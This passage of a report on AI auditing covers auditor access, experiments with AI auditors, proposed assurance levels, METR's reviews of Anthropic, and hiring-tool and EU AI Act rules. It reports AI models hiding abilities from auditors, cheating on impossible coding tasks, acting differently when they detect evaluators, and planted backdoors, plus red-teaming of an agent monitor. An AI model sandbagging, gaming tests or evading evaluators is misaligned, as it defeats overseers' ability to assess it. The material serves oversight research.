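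They also trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it put these patients' odds of dying at about a fifth of what they should have been. When the auditor could run code, it found the affected group in all three runs with each kind of access. When it had the parameters but couldn't run code, it found the group in at most two of three runs, so running code mattered more than seeing the parameters.

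A network with 20 inputs or fewer is easy to map without seeing its internals, so this result may not apply to large language models, which accept almost any text. The auditor still needed the parameters to repair a network, and a short script did the repairs better.

### Giving the auditor earlier test results

None of these experiments gave the auditor training records or real outcomes, which mattered most in the hospital studies. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues came closest to outside-the-box access in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), by giving AI auditors transcripts of the audited model's earlier tests. The auditors then invented scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and other models scored the results from 1 to 10.

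The scores for cheating on impossible coding tasks rose for all four pairs of auditor and model when the auditors had the transcripts, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But most of the increase also appeared when the auditors got only the summary of the research paper behind the tests. It disappeared when the researchers described the same kind of cheating differently. Giving the auditors real software to base their scenarios on lowered one pair's score from 4.8 to 1.3. Nobody knows the models' true rate of cheating, so it isn't clear which score is more accurate. An audit report that gave only one of the two scores would not show how much that score depended on the auditor's instructions.

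### From access to assurance

An auditor that finds most faults doesn't provide much assurance if it also reports faults in sound models. AuditBench can't measure how often this happens, because all its models have a planted behaviour. The UK game can, but with only five models. The only model the team cleared in the first phase was hiding its abilities, and so was one of the two it cleared in the second. Assuming that all five models were honest would have been more accurate than relying on the team's verdicts, since three of them were honest.

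In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited small networks that check radiotherapy requests. It read only their parameters and ran no code. It named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 networks but cleared only two of five healthy ones without being pressed for an answer. Running the networks on about 400,000 requests and comparing the results with the written rules caught every flaw.

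False alarms were also common when a strong auditor used queries alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models trained on data from real stroke patients and mixed them with eight unaltered ones. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60 per cent of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't there.

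The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the unaltered models. Suppose, as in the earlier audit risk example, that a system has a 40 per cent chance of a material fault. If an auditor reports some problem in 96 per cent of faulty systems and 88 per cent of sound ones, a report of a problem raises that chance only to about 42 per cent, so the reader has to check the specific problem described. The order of the list helped, because the auditor put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs in which it found the flaw.

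Planted flaws also let auditors estimate their own detection risk, which is otherwise mostly guesswork. The three runs on each stroke model always agreed, so they count as one test per model, and the auditor found 23 of 24 flaws. That suggests a detection risk of about 4 per cent, but with so few models it could be as high as the 20 per cent implied by Clark's 80/20 rule, a rate that was too high to meet the target audit risk of 0.05. The estimate also applies only to large flaws of the three kinds Liu and Yang planted, and they instructed the auditor to look for those kinds.

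## Proposed assurance levels for AI companies, and the reviews carried out so far

The auditors in those experiments examined one model at a time. A company that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, runs many models at once, and the danger they pose also depends on how well the company guards them and how it decides what to release. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies. Several members of the group work for organisations that carry out such reviews, so they have an interest in the idea's success.

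### The four levels

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box, with some filters switched off on request; a few internal documents | Grey-box; samples of logs, records of computing use, safety documents, staff from several teams | White-box for all models; training data; any person, system or decision | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs and visits at short notice |
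| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; a few interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests; comparing practice with policy; checking that customers get the audited model | Automatic monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of major decisions as staff make them | Hardware checks; several separate audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers; surprise inspections |
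| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | The company's test results held up when repeated, and it followed its release rule | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The company complied with limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
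| Can't detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

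Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates loose and very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and think the most advanced companies should aim to reach level 2 soon. In January they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, though heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. They envision using level 4 for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

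The example conclusion for level 1 has the negative wording that accountants use for limited assurance. At level 2 the wording is positive, because the auditor has repeated some of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a level 1 review wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other industries. They call the access at level 1 "black-box", but it includes output probabilities, which would usually make it grey-box.

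The auditor's independence also increases with the level. At level 1, auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. At level 2, they also wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company, and can't depend on one client for their income. From level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

### Why mistakes are easier to catch than lies

At level 1, the auditor takes the company's formal statements largely at face value. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. These assumptions do little harm if the company is merely careless, because it has no reason to steer the auditor away from mistakes it doesn't know about.

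Suppose a company lists 100 safety tests and has misreported five of them by accident. An auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. But if the company ran another test and left it off the list because it disliked the result, the auditor could repeat all 100 without discovering the omission.

To catch that, the auditor needs a record the company can't easily edit. At level 3, one such record is compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its chips. If the known training runs and customer traffic account for only 80 per cent of the chips' work, the auditor can ask about the other 20 per cent. A company determined to cheat could falsify those records too, but a level 3 auditor assumes the monitoring works. Level 4 auditors don't assume this, so they test samples of the hardware for tampering and use several teams that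 share no tools or suppliers.

### How a true finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can be right about the part of a company they examined and still give readers the wrong idea of the whole company.

They call the first portfolio blindness, in which the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system. A public chatbot may refuse every dangerous request while the company's engineers use a newer version with fewer filters and permission to change code. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, describes the same problem. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use long before that. The paper cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company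 that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

Configuration drift occurs when the company changes something around the model after the audit, or when the auditor tested a different set-up from the one in use. The company might add a web browser, loosen a filter or send some users to a cheaper model. Comparing hashes of the model wouldn't reveal the change, just as it wouldn't reveal the invented bank's extra rule against people who had recently moved house.

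Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse to write a complete attack program but supply each piece in a separate conversation. An agent that makes hundreds of small, harmless-looking decisions over several days could do damage that no test of single answers would predict. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if strong controls are in place.

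In the fourth case, the auditor checks security at the wrong boundary. A company can protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, yet store the model's parameters on a poorly guarded server. Someone who steals the parameters can then run the model without any of those protections. At least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

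A level 1 audit rules out only some of these errors, such as confusing a model with the system built around it. At level 2, the auditor also checks that the deployed models are the ones that were audited. But each check covers only one day, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to expire when any of those conditions changes.

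### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Most of the reviews that can be placed on this scale come from METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models. Brundage and colleagues count one of these reviews among the first at level 1. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotaging the company's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Brundage and colleagues set the same limit for level 1.

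In March, METR (2026) reviewed the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR (2026) was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the company's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the case was a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

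METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would have missed this. The miscounted answer also shows that a careful reader can catch an honest mistake without access to the model.

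METR also tested some safeguards directly. According to METR's list of its work, one staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. The three weeks of testing at Anthropic gave more direct evidence about its controls than a longer review of the company's description of them could have, but only about the parts that were attacked.

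Deeper access did not immediately become standard. The October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The review relied solely on the company's internal report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions.

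### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its deepest review so far, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could outpace the company's safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

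The reviewers saw internal data, including measurements from each main stage of training and the computing power Anthropic used for it. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own estimates of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing this access as unprecedented.

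METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Progress on the index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

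When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

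The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

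The numerical difference is tiny, but the public wording suggested more confidence than the private report supported. An estimate so close to 2 leaves a considerable chance that the true figure is higher. Even a skilled reader with only the public report could not have found the difference in wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold, which the company had not reported.

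This assessment comes close to level 2 in length and access. But it covered the pace of research, not the company's safeguards, and Anthropic supplied the data. A level 2 auditor would also have to look for evidence that the company hadn't prepared for them.

### Judging a conclusion without its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Mowshowitz reports that the redacted details included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

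METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether a finding depended significantly on missing information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can therefore check some of the argument. The index figures are public, so someone who thinks the comparison with other developers is fairer can use 1.4 instead of 1.9. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 also shows that the public evidence supports "faster" much better than "twice as fast". For the rest, readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. Another careful team with the same access might have reached a different figure,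 and readers can't tell how different.

Redactions don't always matter this much. The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had only five, and METR judged that revealing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR also corrected the stated reason for one redaction, which hid commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. Readers still had to trust METR's judgment of the redactions, but on a much smaller point.

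Shortly before the November assessment, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, proposed a useful standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Readers who can see the evidence can also tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one. The November assessment meets Cotra's standard for the index but not for the evidence METR considered most important.

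### The companies' offers to host evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify the slowdown. These "embedded" evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

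The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, replied six days later with an open letter that more than 100 people signed. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. The evaluators must have full editorial control, can't do other significant business with the company, and can't accept payment that depends on their findings. They should also disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists further demands, including access to the board, protection from retaliation, and the same access to systems, data and workspaces as the company's own assessors.

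Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and that it was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity group. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that six METR staff received company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analyses. These terms are a clear improvement on those Jurkovic and colleagues worked under, though the right to redact remains.

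OpenAI moved more cautiously, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate White House accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

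All of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports concern sabotage, misalignment or automated research. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also cover information security and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect companies more than it protects the public.

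### Cost and staff

An audit that costs a million dollars or more is a heavy burden for a small developer. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable infrastructure to reduce the price, though they concede companies may need to spend the savings on more testing as the stakes rise. They reserve level 2 for the most advanced companies, which can best afford it.

Money is probably not the main constraint at the moment. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough for about 70 engagements at $1 million each. Its work at Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week.

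Qualified people are harder to find. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo also says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor subcontract specialists, but this helps only if enough specialists exist outside the companies.

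### Confidentiality

Every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" can study a rival's secrets if its members stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. An AI company could give evaluators monitored laptops, keep the most sensitive files on its premises, or split the audit so that no outsider sees everything. Evaluators need privacy too, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), because without it their independence and results are hard to trust.

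These measures protect what the evaluator sees, but they don't determine what the public may read. Chiodo thinks a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if it reserves the right to redact from the start. The lawyer Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Amodei's promise not to remove unfavourable findings only partly addresses these concerns, because evidence can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing.

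Letting another body see the full report would help more. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to receive unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full November assessment, which would let someone other than METR and Anthropic judge the missing evidence.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR relies on donations to avoid depending on the companies it evaluates. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from these companies, although they have given it access to their models and free use of them.

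*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that this isn't enough, because many evaluators share donors and staff with the industry. One example is Guidelight, whose chief executive was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A follow-up essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

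The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would close some of these gaps. Another proposal, published by Tech Policy Press, would have frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, though they would still depend on the industry as a whole.

Some of the donors whom Bak-Coleman criticises may also have reason to prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones, because they give money out of fear of an AI catastrophe. METR has shown no obvious deference to Anthropic, since it rejected the company's evidence in May and its public account of the acceleration in November. These published disagreements are somewhat reassuring, but they can't show what an evaluator left out.

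A harder problem is that the company decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's standard can't address this, and neither donations nor a common fund would. A legal requirement for audits, such as the one in Illinois, could make access depend less on the company's goodwill.

Chiodo worries that embedded evaluators with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost friends, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Forum's demand for several evaluators is a reasonable safeguard, because another team may contradict one that has grown too friendly with the company's staff.

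### Immature methods

The most basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of what evaluators are supposed to check. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". There are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a test of good behaviour may just have learned the test in training. Companies' claims are also too vague to prove or disprove.

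Models may recognise their evaluators as well. Krywko describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who they appeared to be talking to. The models tended to be more cautious and to reason at greater length when they appeared to be talking to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Even complete access to a model's parameters doesn't solve such problems, as the UK auditing game showed when specialists cleared a model that was hiding its abilities.

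Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that each developer state its safety claims specifically enough for evaluators to verify or falsify them and publish the result. For example, an evaluator could test the claim that monitors cover every internal use of a model by looking for a use they miss.

Cotra wants outsiders to investigate open questions as scientists do, without waiting for companies to make suitable claims, and to publish as much of the evidence as possible. This approach suits questions that no company has addressed, as in METR's work on the pace of research. It is less suited to giving a customer or regulator a yes-or-no answer, and companies have less control over where the investigation leads.

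## Laws that fix how deep an audit must go

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic invited it. A law can require an audit without the company's consent, but lawmakers then have to decide what the auditor must do. New York City prescribes a calculation. For the few systems that need an outside assessor, the European Union lists the evidence the assessor can demand and in what order. Illinois prescribes the question an auditor must answer and leaves most of the method open.

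### One ratio for every hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of the law, describes it as the world's first to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

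The audit centres on the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides that share by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, though, and the published figure might help someone sue.

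How strongly a ratio of 0.80 suggests a real difference also depends on how many people the tool assessed. Selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent give that ratio. If the tool assessed 100 men and 100 women, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more roughly 15 per cent of the time. With 1,000 of each, it almost never would. When a tool rejects few people, the ratio can also be close to 1 even if rejection rates differ widely. A tool that passes 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another has a ratio of 0.92, but it rejects the second group five times as often.

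Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool has scored 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 500 of each above the median. An auditor who follows the rules exactly will publish a ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, the selection rates are 8 per cent for men and 2 per cent for women, so the real ratio is 0.25.

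An audit can also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer's version selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, its ratio is 0.60. If its records are pooled with those of an equally large employer whose version selects 50 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the combined rates are 40 and 45 per cent. An applicant to the first employer would learn very little from the resulting ratio of 0.89.

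### What the ratio leaves unexamined

*Null Compliance* avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because the audits measure only one kind of bias, disparate impact by race and gender. A tool that marks down older applicants or people with disabilities can still have perfect ratios. The auditor doesn't have to look at the code, the training data or the target, or check whether people with high scores turn out to be good at the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well in the audit.

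The same limit applied to the care management algorithm, where the important fault was choosing cost as the target. Suppose a hiring tool predicts which applicants will stay longest, because the employer's records show who left but not who did good work. The impact ratio might reveal a gap between men and women, but it can't show whether the target caused it.

The audit measures outcomes, which many document reviews don't. An auditor who calculates the ratios from raw applicant records has direct evidence on one narrow question, and that evidence may support reasonable assurance on that question if the records are complete. But a job applicant who reads "independent bias audit" on a company's website will probably assume that somebody examined the tool more widely.

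### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators searched for the documents that 391 employers would have to post if the law applied to them. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80.

The study couldn't establish that most employers were breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools are covered, and one that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several is outside the law. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer ignored the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. The study calls this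 "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the good ratios hard to interpret. An employer whose auditor finds a ratio of 0.6 can drop the tool, change how recruiters use it, or accept a lawyer's advice that the law never applied. If employers with poor results do these things more often than those with good results, the published audits will look reassuring even if the typical tool has a poor ratio. Nobody outside the companies knows how many unpublished audits exist.

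Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, which sometimes made even the one calculation the law requires hard to do.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found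 one.

If all 17 were real breaches, the department's review had a detection risk of about 94 per cent. They were only potential breaches, though, and some employers may have a good argument that the law doesn't cover them. The state's auditors found so much more by knowing what a compliant audit report should contain and reading the companies' material with that in mind, and they didn't need source code or a trained model to do it.

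The department had also relied mainly on complaints to find breaches. That can't work well for this law, since an applicant turned down by software rarely knows that the software exists, let alone its impact ratio. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the department committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations. They advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

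### Reading the source code at pymetrics

Before the city's law took effect, researchers at Northeastern University had examined a hiring tool much more deeply. The company pymetrics asked job applicants to play short computer games that measured traits such as attention and attitude to risk. It trained a model for each client to recognise applicants who played like that client's successful employees. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it against the four-fifths rule and adjusted it if it failed.

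Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues described the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The Northeastern team had the source code, documentation and data, and it set out to answer these questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Does the model use an applicant's race or gender directly?
- Could someone get a biased model past the fairness test, by accident or on purpose?
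- Do the company's procedures protect against human error?
- Are the assumptions behind the test sound?

Pymetrics passed, with some suggestions for improvement. An auditor under Local Law 144 could have calculated an impact ratio for a finished pymetrics model but couldn't have answered most of those questions. For example, if an engineer could switch off the fairness test without anyone noticing, next year's models might be unfair even though last year's ratios were fine. The code audit gives some assurance about models the company hasn't trained yet, which a record of past selections can't provide.

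The pymetrics audit was deep but narrow. The auditors checked whether the company did what it said it did. They didn't test whether the games predict how well people work, so a tool with no value to employers could have passed both this audit and the city's. Pymetrics also paid for the work, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees. The researchers disclosed this and had the right to publish, but an employer who wanted a wholly independent opinion would have reason to hesitate.

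### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan, a place at university or a welfare benefit. Its requirements for these systems are much broader than an impact ratio, and include suitable training data, adequate accuracy, protection against attacks, records of what the system does, and a way for people to oversee it.

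However, the company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider, usually assesses it without outside review. Under Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system match that documentation.

A provider has full access to its own system, but Annex VI doesn't require it to rerun any tests or to have the system checked by people who didn't build it. The invented bank's loan model would be high-risk because it decides who gets credit. But its faults didn't appear in the documents, so its developers could compare the documents with the development process in good faith and sign the declaration of conformity.

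Hiring tools also fall under Annex VI, so the same software could be audited very differently in New York and Europe. New York has an outsider check one number, while Europe has someone who works for the provider consider almost everything that matters. The European review covers better questions, and a careful provider will find more faults with it than New York's auditor would, but a careless provider may find fewer.

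National authorities can check a provider's work after the system is on the market, and can demand the documentation and data sets. They can get the source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. With these powers, an authority could carry out an expert technical examination, but its staff would first need a reason to choose that system from the many on sale.

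### Annex VII and the locked model

Under the Act, some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces or infers their emotions, may need this assessment. Providers that follow the official European standards in full can assess their own biometric systems instead. AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, goes through the approval procedure for that product, with parts of Annex VII added.

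Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and then the particular AI system. Its access to the AI system grows in steps:

| Evidence | What the notified body can do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | Examine it | Always |
| Data sets | Get full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires |
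| Further evidence and tests | Require the provider to supply or run them | When it needs them for a proper assessment |
| Its own tests | Test the system directly | When the provider's tests don't satisfy it |
| Trained model | Get access to the model and its relevant parameters | When it needs this to assess compliance, has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and makes a reasoned request |

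Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property also apply to the last step.

There is a good case for prioritizing access to data well above access to parameters. Records were the key evidence against both the hypothetical bank's accuracy figure and the care management algorithm, and white-box tools often added little in the experiments on access. A notified body that has the data sets and permission to run its own tests should catch most ordinary mistakes without inspecting the model's parameters.

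The condition on the last step works badly for faults that ordinary tests can't trigger. Face recognition software, for example, might have a hidden flaw that makes it accept anyone wearing glasses with a particular pattern. The data sets look normal because the provider bought the model from a supplier who trained it elsewhere, and the system passes every test on ordinary photographs. To get the parameters, the notified body must argue that its other methods have proved insufficient, but those methods have produced only good results, so it would have to argue from what the tests can't cover.

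A notified body could make that argument, and Casper and colleagues have supplied most of it in their case against relying on queries alone. But Annex VII doesn't specify how much testing exhausts the reasonable means, or who decides if the provider disagrees. A cautious assessor with a deadline, whose client can choose another notified body next time, may prefer not to make the argument.

If the training data fail to meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. If the system passes, its certificate lasts at most four years, or five for a regulated product. During that time, the provider must have any changes that could affect compliance assessed, and the notified body makes periodic audits and may run more tests. Most of the one-off audits in the earlier cases had no comparable consequences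 or follow-up.

### Which European duties apply now

As of December 2026, providers don't yet have to carry out either procedure. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the standards that providers were supposed to follow were late. The EU therefore amended the Act in 2026, through a package of changes known as the digital omnibus. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, credit, welfare and biometrics.
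- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore run for years without anyone assessing it under the Act.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke failures, and must assess and reduce the serious risks they find. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access to a model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

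That power comes closer to an expert technical examination than anything providers of hiring tools will face in 2027. But the Commission may use it only when the information a provider has given it isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. A provider could go for years without such an evaluation, so the power's existence gives no assurance about any particular model.

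### A yearly audit in Illinois

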